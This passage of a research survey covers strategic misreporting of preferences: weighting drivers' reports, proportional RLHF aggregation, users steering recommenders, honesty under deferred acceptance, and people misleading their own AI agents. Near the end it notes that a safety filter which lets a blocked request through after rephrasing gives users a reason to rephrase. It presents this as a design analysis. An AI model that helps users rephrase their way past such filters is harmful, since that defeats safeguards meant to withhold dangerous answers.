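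The method also shifts weight over time toward the drivers whose reports prove most accurate. With N drivers over T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate driver by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 5 drivers and 500 rounds, that bound is about 0.12 per round. In a simulation of this size, the most accurate driver's share of the weight rose from 20 percent to over 90 percent. The median of the reports can't match this because it doesn't take past accuracy into account.

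The guarantee covers a driver's weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight. If she can guess what the others will report, she can sometimes raise that share slightly by misreporting. The method also assumes that drivers care about their weight and not about what the model says. A driver who wants other people to avoid her street may report congestion that isn't there, even if doing so lowers her weight. Like audits, the method doesn't help with matters of taste.

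### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues set a different goal, which they call population-proportional alignment. If 20 percent of raters like one reply best, the model should give it about 20 percent of the time. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but a trainer who has only anonymous comparisons can't tell how many raters put each reply first.

The comparisons give an upper limit on the share of raters whose favorite is a given reply. If only 20 percent of raters prefer reply C to reply B, at most 20 percent can have C as their favorite. The method compares each reply with every other reply and uses the lowest percentage of raters who prefer it as its limit. The model then gives each reply with a probability proportional to its limit.

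Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C, 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and 20 percent rank them C, B, A. The limits are 50 percent for A, 50 for B and 20 for C. They add up to 120, so the model gives A and B 42 percent of the time each, and C 17 percent of the time. Now suppose the last group claims to rank the replies C, A, B. The limit for B falls to 30 percent, and the model gives A 50 percent of the time, B 30 and C 20. The group's favorite, C, gains 3 percentage points, but its least favorite, A, gains 8.

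In general, a group with a share w of the raters can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For a group of 20 percent, this general limit is a very loose 60 percent, although the limit for this particular group is 20 percent. The method limits how overrepresented a group can become, but it isn't strategyproof, because a rater can still gain by lying.

Because the limits are only estimates, the method can choose compromises that random dictatorship would not. Suppose half the raters rank curry first, salad second and pizza third, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Salad is nobody's favorite, but its limit is 50 percent, the same as for the other two dishes, so it wins a third of the time.

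Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They calculated how much a group could raise the probability of its favorite movie being chosen by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of their method that leans slightly toward widely liked movies. However, proportionality makes the choices less popular. People preferred the basic method's choice to a randomly drawn movie 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF.

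### No tests on strategic raters yet

None of these four papers tests its method on people with a reason to mislead it. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real people's choices but treat those choices as honest. Kim and colleagues calculate the lies they study from honest rankings. Hao and Duan train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels are busy. The "workers" who report on the channels are radio receivers with different amounts of noise.

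Some paid workers lie when it benefits them. Hao and Duan cite studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in which many workers falsely claimed to have the background or devices that better-paid tasks required. Those workers gained directly from lying, whereas a rater who distorts her comparisons gains only if she cares how the model will behave and has some idea of how her answers affect it. Many paid raters may not care. Users who rate replies from a model they rely on are more likely to care, as are members of a campaign group.

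Researchers could test this directly by assigning each rater a goal for the trained model and paying her more the closer the model comes to it, as Louis and colleagues did with numbers from 1 to 100. They could then compare raters' answers under pooled RLHF with their answers under a vote on each query, to see whether people find the profitable lies and whether they stop lying when it no longer earns them more.

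## Do people change their behavior to steer systems that watch them?

Nobody has run that experiment on raters, but researchers have run a similar one on music listeners. A recommender is a program that chooses the next song, video or post for a user. It learns mostly from what she plays, likes, skips or lingers on, and its designers usually assume her reaction to a song depends only on the song. If she knows the program is learning from her, her reaction may also depend on what she wants it to play next week.

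Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 unit to a user now. If she watches it, her next ten videos will all show cats, worth 0.3 each to her. If she skips it, she will get a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching gains her 1 unit now but loses her 2 over the next ten videos, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. Her skip misrepresents her opinion of the video, although it accurately reflects the feed she wants.

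Changing one's behavior to steer a personal feed is similar to giving a misleading demonstration or a false label, but the feed serves only one person. Often the user is just teaching the system, like the paperclip-maker who feigned indifference. She also gives up very little, since a few seconds spent on one video can affect hundreds of later recommendations.

### An experiment with a music player

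In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the person did, so the songs could not explain differences between groups.

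The researchers varied only what they told people. Half heard at the start that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The other half heard that the study was about what the general population likes. In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no new information.

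People who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. The group given no new information fell between them, about three ratings from each. People who thought listening time mattered also varied it more from song to song, but the evidence for this was weak.

Expecting recommendations also led people to make 3.6 more ratings, 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 more clicks on other controls, such as pause. They spent less time on each song, which suggests that they were sorting the songs more than enjoying them.

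Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect), since telling people that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the listening-time group gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. They also point out that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 ratings among frequent users of music services, who probably gain most from good recommendations, and 1.5 among infrequent users.

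Another result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people were trying to improve their own recommendations, information about the algorithm should have changed behavior most among people who expected to receive them. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. People who expected no recommendations also changed their behavior, perhaps out of habit or to help the study.

The experiment also can't show whether anyone misreported, because the researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed. Someone who rates twice as many songs may be rating them all honestly. It doesn't show how many people adapted, or whether adapting improved their recommendations. Real platforms seldom explain what they track, so their users have to guess.

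### What people say they do

After the experiment, 53 percent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behavior between sessions. When asked about the platforms they normally use, about 47 percent described steering their recommendations, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The researchers had ChatGPT sort these answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so these shares are rough.

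Some people hide things from the algorithm. They browse in private mode, keep several accounts, or avoid liking a song they enjoy so that the artist won't fill their feed. One participant clicked "like" on YouTube for things they disliked, and "dislike" for things they liked, to stay unpredictable. Others try to help the algorithm. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands.

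Users of other platforms describe the same habits. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60 percent said they act to influence their future feed. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), one interviewee described choosing the direct opposite of an unwanted recommendation. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. The users pressed buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove unsuitable posts and get more relevant ones. To get more variety, they often changed their behavior deliberately, for example by skipping quickly past videos they would normally enjoy.

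People may also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes activists who believe a platform suppresses certain content and engage with that content so that the algorithm will recommend it more widely.

There is less evidence from experiments on working platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change, and the effects on users' feeds and engagement outlasted the campaign. This shows that behavior on a real platform acts as a report of preferences, but not that users meant to steer the recommender.

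*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not behave strategically, partly because they rarely consider how the whole system will respond. This is a good reason to doubt that people find the best strategy, but they could still use simple ones that take much less thought, such as skipping a video to see fewer like it.

### Steering can help until the algorithm changes

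*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a platform that announces its algorithm and a user who then decides how to respond to each recommendation. A naive user does whatever is best for her in the moment, while a strategic user considers what the platform will eventually infer about her.

Suppose a film service sorts its users into people who like horror, people who like comedy and people who like both. It has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service classifies her as liking both and shows her equal numbers of each, so she enjoys half of what she sees. If she ignores the two comedies, it shows her almost only horror, and she enjoys about 80 percent. This also benefits the service, which is designed to get clicks.

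Steering is harmful when the service uses the same data to plan a different algorithm. Suppose it considers showing fewer violent films, which include most of the horror films she likes. It infers from its records that she has no interest in comedies, so it expects to lose her clicks. But under the new algorithm she might start clicking on comedies and ignoring horror. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that a service can predict that clicks will fall when they would rise. Its forecasts can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the service can model nearly any behavior.

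Better user categories can also backfire. If the service adds a category that more closely fits the taste a user pretends to have but gives her a worse feed, she has to distort her behavior further to avoid it, and the service may get fewer clicks.

The same problem affects ordinary product tests. If a new algorithm gets more likes, its users may be happier, but Cen and colleagues point out that they may instead be less satisfied with its suggestions and giving more likes to correct the algorithm.

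### Hiding from a platform that wants to help

In Haupt and colleagues' model, the platform has the same goals as its users, but some users still hide what they like. The platform first shows everyone a few varied clips, then chooses each user's feed based on what they watched.

Suppose most users like football and comedy, while a smaller group likes opera and comedy. An opera fan enjoys 90 percent of the opera and comedy clips and none of the football. The trial period is so short that she will watch an average of 0.3 comedy clips and 0.3 opera clips if she watches only what she likes. Each of those clips is worth 1 unit to her. The later feed is worth 1.8 units if it is opera and nothing if it is football. The platform will give her football if she has watched comedy but no opera, because most users who do that are football fans.

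If she watches the comedy clips she likes, she gains 0.3 units on average. But she has a 26 percent chance of watching at least one comedy clip and a 74 percent chance of watching no opera, so she ends up with football 19 percent of the time. Her expected loss is 0.35 units, so she does better to skip comedy.

Haupt and colleagues also describe minority users watching clips they don't enjoy from their own niche, to look more typical. This wouldn't help the user in this example once she avoids comedy, but some TikTok users in the survey reported doing it.

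Steering can also hurt others in the same group. If opera fans avoid comedy, the platform learns this pattern, and a fan who watches comedy looks even less like an opera fan. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, anyone in a group that steers would be at least as well off if the others in the group behaved naturally.

They propose three changes. The platform could assume that opera fans are more common than its data suggest. It would then need less evidence before showing someone opera, but it might also show opera to some football fans. It could promise to ignore views of comedy clips, which everyone likes. Opera fans could then watch comedy freely, but the platform would have less information for choosing their feeds. Or it could choose better trial clips, although the most enjoyable clips often reveal little about how people's tastes differ.

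### How long a user has to hold out

Steering is harder when the platform maximizes viewing time and the user has trouble limiting it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue. She watches tempting items longer than rewarding ones, so the platform has an incentive to show her the tempting ones.

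Suppose a tempting item is worth 9 units to her and a rewarding one 10. If enough other users behave as she does, the platform may offer rewarding items from the start. Otherwise, she has to refuse a tempting item to reveal what she wants. She then gets nothing in the first step and 10 in every later step, instead of 9 in every step. If she values each step at γ times the one before, refusing is better when

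10γ/(1 − γ) > 9/(1 − γ),

so γ must be above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here must exceed 10 steps. If the tempting item were worth only 5 units, 2 steps would be enough. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps watching what the platform prefers.

A button that signals disinterest can shorten this horizon, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose the tempting item holds a user's attention twice as long as the rewarding one, and pressing the button takes away 0.5 units of value. If she presses it, she can still watch the tempting item just under half the time, and the platform will expect more viewing time from rewarding items. Her first step is then worth about 4 units instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 10 steps to 6. The result assumes that the platform knows how each type of user behaves and that she knows what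 each item is worth to her, which may be difficult for someone who watches on impulse.

### Winning a decision or getting the right one

Much research on strategic behavior toward algorithms concerns strategic classification, in which people change the traits an algorithm measures to get a favorable decision. A loan applicant might close a credit card because the lender's formula favors people with fewer cards, although this doesn't make her any more likely to repay. She wants the loan whether or not she is a good risk. A listener using a recommender, by contrast, usually wants it to predict her taste correctly, and she knows it will keep learning from what she does.

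A lender can sensibly ignore features that are easy to fake, but a recommender that ignored every deliberate signal would lose some of the most useful information its users give it. And if a platform responds to strategic likes by tracking how fast people scroll, users may learn to control that too.

### Ways to make steering unnecessary

Explicit controls let a user say what she wants without giving up anything she enjoys. Haupt and colleagues argue that platforms can therefore use such feedback without worrying that users are answering strategically. The thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song suggests this is too optimistic when the button rates a song and the listener wants to express a preference about a genre. A button for "more punk" would suit that listener better. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend offering several algorithms, such as a personalized feed and a chronological one, so that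 users can switch when their mood changes.

However, controls take effort to use. Li and colleagues cite research showing that only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback, and that these users tend to be more expressive. Controls are also less reliable when people share a feed. If three flatmates share a speaker, nothing stops one of them from exaggerating their taste by pressing "more punk", just as nothing stops them from telling the thermostat "37 degrees".

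Another approach is to let people teach the recommender separately from watching, with a button like Shirali's or a private mode that the recommender ignores. In the TikTok survey, about 30 percent of respondents said they would watch a wider range of content in a private mode. The platform learns less this way, but what it learns is easier to interpret.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry call a platform trustworthy only if a user's natural behavior is optimal and also gives the user at least a stated level of utility. The second condition is needed because a platform can remove the reason to steer and still serve its users badly. For example, a service that showed only films everyone hates would be strategyproof, since ignoring them all is both the natural response and the best one.

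The platform can also expect people to steer and interpret their behavior accordingly. Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform that does this perfectly produces at least as much welfare as one that takes behavior at face value. To do this, the platform has to know how common each taste is, but most of its data come from people who may already be steering. It also has to know what users believe about the algorithm. In the music experiment, different instructions about what the algorithm tracked changed the number of ratings by 80 percent.

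## How often do people tell the truth when it is their best strategy?

People can often gain by steering a recommender. Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, so the theory predicts that everyone will be honest. Most of the evidence on whether people actually are honest comes from schools, universities and hospitals, which have to ration places without selling them. Che, Grenet and He (2025) note in *Allocating Students to Schools* that tuition fees could balance supply and demand for popular schools, but public education would then no longer be free.

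Many admissions systems use deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant ranks the schools, and each school gives applicants priority by criteria such as test scores or distance. In the first round, all applicants apply to their first choices. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next school on their lists, and a school may drop someone it was holding to make room for an applicant with higher priority. The places become final when the rejections stop.

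Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply to three schools with one place each. Ann and Ben rank them North, South, West, and Cara ranks them South, North, West. Ben has top priority at North and Ann has top priority at South. In the first round, North holds Ben and rejects Ann, while South holds Cara. Ann then applies to South, which drops Cara. Cara applies to North, which keeps Ben, so she ends up at West.

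Ann lost nothing by trying North first, because South had held its place for Cara only provisionally. Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, South would have given Cara the place permanently in the first round. Ann would have ended up at West, so she would have done better to rank South first.

In deferred acceptance, the other applicants' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools would take Ann if she ranked them first. Here those schools are South and West. Her own list can't change this set, and she gets the school in it that she ranks highest. She therefore does best to rank the schools honestly, whatever the others do.

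This guarantee covers only the applicants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which puts AI agents in such markets, cites the economist Alvin Roth's proof that no procedure can be strategyproof for both sides and also always respect everyone's priorities and preferences as deferred acceptance does.

### Honesty in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people's preferences, so they know when someone misreports. In a 2006 experiment by Chen and Sönmez, groups of 36 students competed for 36 places at seven schools. Each student ranked the schools once and was paid according to where the school they got stood in their assigned preferences. Under deferred acceptance, between 55 and 72 percent ranked the schools honestly, depending on how the researchers had set the preferences. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports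 that honesty rates in later studies range from 16 percent to over 90 percent.

Nearly all of those studies used students. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents from the Colchester area in England, along with 216 students. Each person competed with 17 others for 18 places at seven schools. For parents, a place at their assigned favorite paid 55 pounds and a place at their least favorite paid 2. They could see how many places each school had, how many rivals had higher priority there and how many rivals liked it best.

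Under deferred acceptance, where honesty is the best strategy, only 26 percent of parents and 22 percent of students ranked the schools honestly. Other parents faced one of two procedures that can reward lying, and 29 percent were honest under one and 23 percent under the other. So parents were not visibly more honest when honesty was their best strategy. About 88 percent of the parents had passed a quiz on how their procedure worked.

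Many people moved schools that seemed out of reach down their lists, or moved popular schools up. Students made cruder mistakes than parents. Some participants had such high priority at their favorite school that they were sure to get in if they ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, 1 of 24 parents in this position did not rank it first, compared with 16 of 48 students.

The task in *School Choice with Appeals* by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) was simpler. Seven participants competed for six places at three schools, knew one another's preferences and priorities, and played ten rounds. Without appeals, they ranked the schools truthfully 29 percent of the time under deferred acceptance and 28 percent under immediate acceptance. Three schools can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking picked at random would be truthful 17 percent of the time.

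### Lies that change nothing

These figures count every departure from the true ranking, however trivial. To see which ones mattered, Cerrone and colleagues replaced each dishonest list with the honest one and reran the procedure with everyone else's list unchanged. Under deferred acceptance without appeals, only about 9 percent of the dishonest lists had changed the person's school, always for the worse. Under immediate acceptance, almost two-thirds had done so, and about 40 percent of those changes were improvements.

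The parents' results were similar. No misreport could help them under deferred acceptance, and most of the roughly 80 parents who misreported got the same school they would have gotten by being honest. The other 14 did worse, by an average of 2.4 places on their true rankings. Freer and colleagues also tested a procedure that ignores priorities and makes the average assigned rank as good as possible. Misreporting under that procedure hurt 41 percent of all parents and helped 6 percent.

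Most lies are harmless because much of a ranking has no effect. North would never take Ann, so she can rank it anywhere, as long as she puts South above West.

Deferred acceptance sometimes leaves two students with places they would both like to swap, because the swap would violate someone's priority. In the parents' experiment, about 35 percent of participants could have improved their placement through trades that hurt no other participant.

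### Applicants who turn down free money

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe applicants' true preferences, so they look for rankings that few applicants could sincerely hold. Israel introduced a version of deferred acceptance for graduate psychology programs in 2014, and the organizers explained in many ways that honesty was the best strategy. Some programs offer the same place with or without funding, and the funding is prestigious and carries no obligations. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a program. In 137 of them, or 19.5 percent, the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

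College applicants in Hungary can ask for a tuition waiver at no extra charge. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11 percent of applicants did not ask for one. Between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of these choices affected the outcome, costing the applicants 6,600 dollars on average.

Applicants in the Australian state of Victoria can list the same course at full price or with a government subsidy of about 60 percent. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied applicants in 2007 who had room left on their lists and had listed a full-price course that was also available with the subsidy. Of these 2,915 people, 1,009 left out the cheaper version. But only 14 to 201 of them ended up worse off as a result, depending on where they would have ranked the missing course. As applicants revised their lists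 over several months, more of them left out a cheaper version, but fewer were worse off for it.

American medical graduates apply to hospitals through a modified form of deferred acceptance. It isn't exactly strategyproof, but in simulations using five years of data, at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants each year could have gained by misreporting. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students from 23 medical schools after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. About 17 percent said their list did not match their true preferences. Only 5 percent of the students gave strategy as the reason, while another 11 percent gave other reasons, often a partner or a location, which an economist would count as part of their preferences.

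The 17 percent may therefore be too high, but self-reports can miss mistakes that people don't notice. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money just after the real match, and 23 percent misreported their preferences.

These percentages are hard to compare with the laboratory ones, though they look much better. The Israeli, Hungarian and Australian studies can detect only one kind of misreport, while the parents in Colchester had to put all seven schools in the right order to count as honest.

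### Why people misreport

One explanation is that people don't bother to be accurate about options they don't expect to get. In 2012, the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in several fields, including economics and law. In an earlier paper, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó found that these mistakes became more than four times as common in those fields.

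Misreporting preferences can hurt people when they misjudge their chances, and many are too pessimistic. Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people ranked prizes after getting a hint about their priority. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the worst hint as after the best one. Misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

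Some people also misreport because they misunderstand the mechanism. In Israel and Australia, applicants with weaker academic records misreported more often. But in the Colchester experiment, people with higher scores on a reasoning test were less likely to report truthfully. People who reason well but don't realize that strategizing can't help them may try it more often.

Advice from earlier participants can make people less honest. Rees-Jones cites an experiment in which each group passed advice to the next, and honesty declined over time. There is less evidence about the effect of distrust. Some medical students may have suspected that hospitals were making side deals, and 16 of those surveyed said an interviewer had offered to rank them higher if they ranked the hospital highly. Only 3 of the 16 said they had misreported their preferences, so such offers explain few of the cases of misreporting.

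*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) treats some misreports as deliberate attempts to avoid disappointment. Suppose a student has a 10 percent chance of getting into a school worth 10 to her and is certain to get into another worth 6. Ranking both honestly gives her 6.4 on average, compared with 6 if she leaves out the first school.

Now suppose she also compares her result with what she expected. She has a 90% chance of getting the second school, which feels like a loss of 0.4 because she had a 10% chance of a school worth 4 units more. She has a 10% chance of getting the first school, which feels like a gain of 3.6 because she had a 90% chance of a school worth 4 units less. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain are each 0.36. If losses weigh three times as much as gains, honesty is worth 6.4 + 0.36 − 1.08 = 5.68 to her, and she does better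 to give up on the first school. Deferred acceptance isn't strategyproof for her, because her utility depends on her expectations as well as her school.

These explanations are hard to tell apart using only the lists students submit. A student who leaves out a famous school may be confused, resigned or protecting herself from disappointment, and her list looks the same in each case.

### Making honesty obvious

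Suppose an assistant assigns bedrooms to Ann, Ben and Cara. They all submit rankings, and the assistant goes through them in random order, giving each person the remaining room they ranked highest. Cara likes the large room best, then the medium one, then the small one. If she ranks them honestly, she could end up with the small room. If she lies and puts the medium room first, she could get the medium room. To see that lying can't help, she has to compare the two lists for each possible set of remaining rooms.

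In the other version, the assistant asks each person to pick a room when their turn comes. Cara sees which rooms are left and gets the one she picks, so she doesn't need to work out a strategy.

The economist Shengwu Li calls mechanisms like the second version obviously strategyproof. At the first point where an honest person and a liar would act differently, the worst possible result of honesty must be at least as good as the best possible result of the lie. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) explains that people can then see that honesty is their best strategy without working out what others might do.

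Li tested both versions with prizes instead of rooms. Nearly 30 percent of the submitted rankings were dishonest, but most of the mistakes disappeared when people picked in turn. This result doesn't settle why people misreport, because people who pick in turn don't have to work out that honesty is their best strategy, and they also don't hope for a prize that is already gone.

Few rules can be made this simple. Deferred acceptance generally can't be, however the questions are arranged. The median thermostat isn't obviously strategyproof either if everyone answers at once. A flatmate who wants 25 degrees and says so could get 10, if both of the others ask for 10. If she says 30, she could get 25, if one of the others asks for 25 and the other for 10. Random dictatorship is easier to fix. If the assistant draws a name first and asks only that person, that person gets what they ask for, but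 the assistant learns nothing about what the others want.

### Explaining the rule

If the rule can't change, a better explanation of it may help. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested five descriptions of the same procedure on 542 people, each of whom received one. Participants then played ten rounds for money against three computerized players and answered 18 questions about whether misreporting could help.

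After one group learned the steps of deferred acceptance, 76 percent of its members worked out a full example without a mistake on their first attempt. But the group averaged 56 percent on the questions about misreporting, compared with 54 percent in a group that had learned almost nothing about the procedure. This may explain how parents could pass a quiz and still misreport.

The best description left out the steps. It told people that other people's rankings determine their menu of prizes, that their own ranking can't change this menu, and that they get whichever prize on it they ranked highest. This group averaged 71 percent, compared with 62 percent for a plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategyproofness and 58 percent for a description of the menu that also taught people how to calculate it.

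The descriptions affected people's behavior less than their understanding. People ranked the prizes honestly 59 percent of the time after the best description and 48 percent after the least informative one. But there seemed to be a threshold at a score of roughly 75 to 80 percent on the questions. Most people who scored above it were honest in 80 to 100 percent of rounds, while those below it were honest about half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. A slightly better explanation may therefore achieve little unless it gets people past that threshold. None of the descriptions advised people to be honest, so the experiment doesn't show how much a direct recommendation would add.

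A shared assistant could describe the median thermostat in the same way. It could tell each flatmate that the other two flatmates' answers set a range, and that she will get the temperature in that range closest to her own answer.

### Answers with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people who rate replies for AI training don't have one, especially when the question concerns values. The paper draws on a long line of survey research, including a well-known 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers.

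Some raters have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, which depends on how the question is worded. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. A third group has firm preferences, but its members understand the question differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

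Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same question again later, rewording it and changing the order of the options. When they removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

The result shows that training data can depend heavily on who counts as a reliable rater. It doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, and removing people for inconsistency may also remove particular points of view. Consistency checks also don't catch lies, since a strategic rater who always pretends to dislike humor would pass them more easily than an honest rater who can't decide.

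Strategyproofness doesn't help when a rater has no preference between two replies. It concerns the choice between an honest report and a dishonest one, and here neither answer is a lie, so no incentive can make her answer more informative. The assistant would learn more by letting her say that she doesn't know.

### From school places to shared assistants

The admissions evidence is a good reason for a designer not to assume that flatmates or colleagues will be honest just because honesty is provably their best strategy. It also suggests telling people what their answers can and can't change, instead of explaining the algorithm.

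Other findings carry over less easily. Most families choose a school once, while an assistant may ask about the heating every day, so its users have more chances to learn. But practice may not make them more honest. Freer and colleagues note that in an experiment with a variant of deferred acceptance, the level of honesty stayed about the same over 20 rounds.

Misreports are also more likely to matter when everyone shares one outcome. If three flatmates set the thermostat to the median of their answers, even a small mistake by the flatmate with the middle answer changes the temperature for everyone. By contrast, a student who misranks a school she can't get into usually affects no one.

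The biggest difference is that an assistant may reuse people's answers. A school system can ignore a harmless lie once it has assigned the places. But suppose a flatmate who likes 25 degrees still asks for 37 under the median rule, out of habit. The room stays at 20, so the lie does no harm at first. If the assistant later uses her answer when she is home alone, it will heat the flat to 37.

Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, studied the same problem in college admissions. They prove that in a large market, almost everyone could submit a dishonest list and lose almost nothing by it, and the assignments would still be close to those from honest lists. But the lists would be a poor guide to what applicants want. In simulations of a policy change, predictions that assumed people would submit the same lists again were wrong about the assignments of 40 percent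 of applicants. Predictions from preferences estimated as if the lists were honest, apart from schools left off the end, were wrong for 25 percent.

The error fell to 4.5 percent when Artemov and colleagues assumed only that each applicant got her favorite among the schools that would take her. An assistant could be equally cautious about the flatmate who asked for 37 degrees. The other two asked for 18 and 20, so it can safely conclude only that she prefers 20 to any lower temperature down to 18.

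## What changes when an AI agent does the reporting?

A flatmate who keeps asking for 37 degrees out of habit might do better to let an AI agent report for her. Suppose each flatmate tells a personal agent what she likes, and the agent decides what to report to the shared assistant that runs the heating. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that more than 150 organizations have adopted A2A, a standard that lets AI agents acting for different people or companies delegate tasks and negotiate. A2A specifies how messages are sent but doesn't check whether they are truthful.

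Misreporting can now happen at two points. The flatmate may misstate her preferences to her own agent, or the agent may send the assistant something different from what she said.

### Lying to one's own agent

A personal agent plays the same role as the new mechanism in the proof of the revelation principle, but the agent may not choose the message that is best for its owner. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) works out when a person should still describe herself honestly to the agent.

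Suppose the assistant sets the room to the median of the reported temperatures. The second flatmate wants 20 degrees, and the other two agents report 18 and 25. To save energy, her agent takes one degree off whatever she tells it. If she says 20, the agent reports 19 and the room goes to 19. If she says 21, the agent reports 20 and the room goes to 20, as she wants. She therefore gains by lying to her agent, even though the median rule is strategyproof.

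Write π(t) for the report the agent sends when she describes herself as t, and U(m) for her true utility when it sends m. If t is the truth, the agent's within-range regret is

max U(π(t′)) − U(π(t)),

where the maximum covers every description t′ she could give. Dube proves that this is exactly the most she can gain by misdescribing herself. The proof is short, because choosing a description amounts to choosing one of the reports the agent can be led to send. In the flat, the best of these is 20 and honesty leads to 19, so the regret is one unit.

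An agent with zero regret isn't necessarily useful. One that reports 15 whatever a flatmate tells it gives her no reason to lie, but it doesn't help her either. The result also assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule and that the other agents don't react to its reports, and it covers only one mechanism at a time. Suppose the same agent also books her hotel rooms, but doesn't lower the temperature she gave it when it does so. If she wants 20 and has told it 21, her room will be a degree too warm.

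### Limits placed on agents

Constraints on an agent include taking off a degree, a spending cap, or a safety filter on a language model. Dube proves that when one report is clearly best for the person, no constraint can be binding, truthful and capability-preserving at once. A constraint is binding if an honest description no longer leads the agent to that best report. It is truthful if she still can't gain by lying to the agent. It preserves capability if some description would still lead to the best report.

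The agent that subtracts a degree from the flatmate's request is binding and preserves capability, so she has a reason to lie. If it instead passed on her request but capped it at 19 degrees, lying would gain her nothing, but she couldn't get the 20 she wants. A cap of 23 wouldn't affect her, so she could get 20 and would have no reason to lie.

The reason is that when a binding constraint makes an honest person worse off, she may or may not be able to recover the loss by lying. With some constraints, she can recover only part of it. For example, if the agent takes a degree off her report and also never asks for more than 19.5, she ends up one degree too cold when she is honest, and lying recovers only half a degree.

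A designer can keep people honest by having the agent choose the best report for its owner from those it is allowed to send. If the agent instead chooses first and a filter then changes its choice, people may have a reason to lie. Dube applies this to language models. If a filter blocks an answer but lets it through when the user rephrases the request, users have a reason to rephrase. A model that picks the best allowed answer gives them no such reason, though it makes some answers unavailable, as the designer intends for dangerous requests.

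Dube tested 25 language models from five providers as bidding agents, with a cap that lowered each bid after the model had chosen it. With every model, clients gained by exaggerating to the agent how much they valued the item. Suppose a client does best by bidding half of what an item is worth to her, but the cap limits her agent's bid to 40 percent of the value she states. She can get the bid she wants by overstating the value by a quarter. When five of the models instead chose from a menu of allowed bids, honesty became the client's best strategy with four of them.

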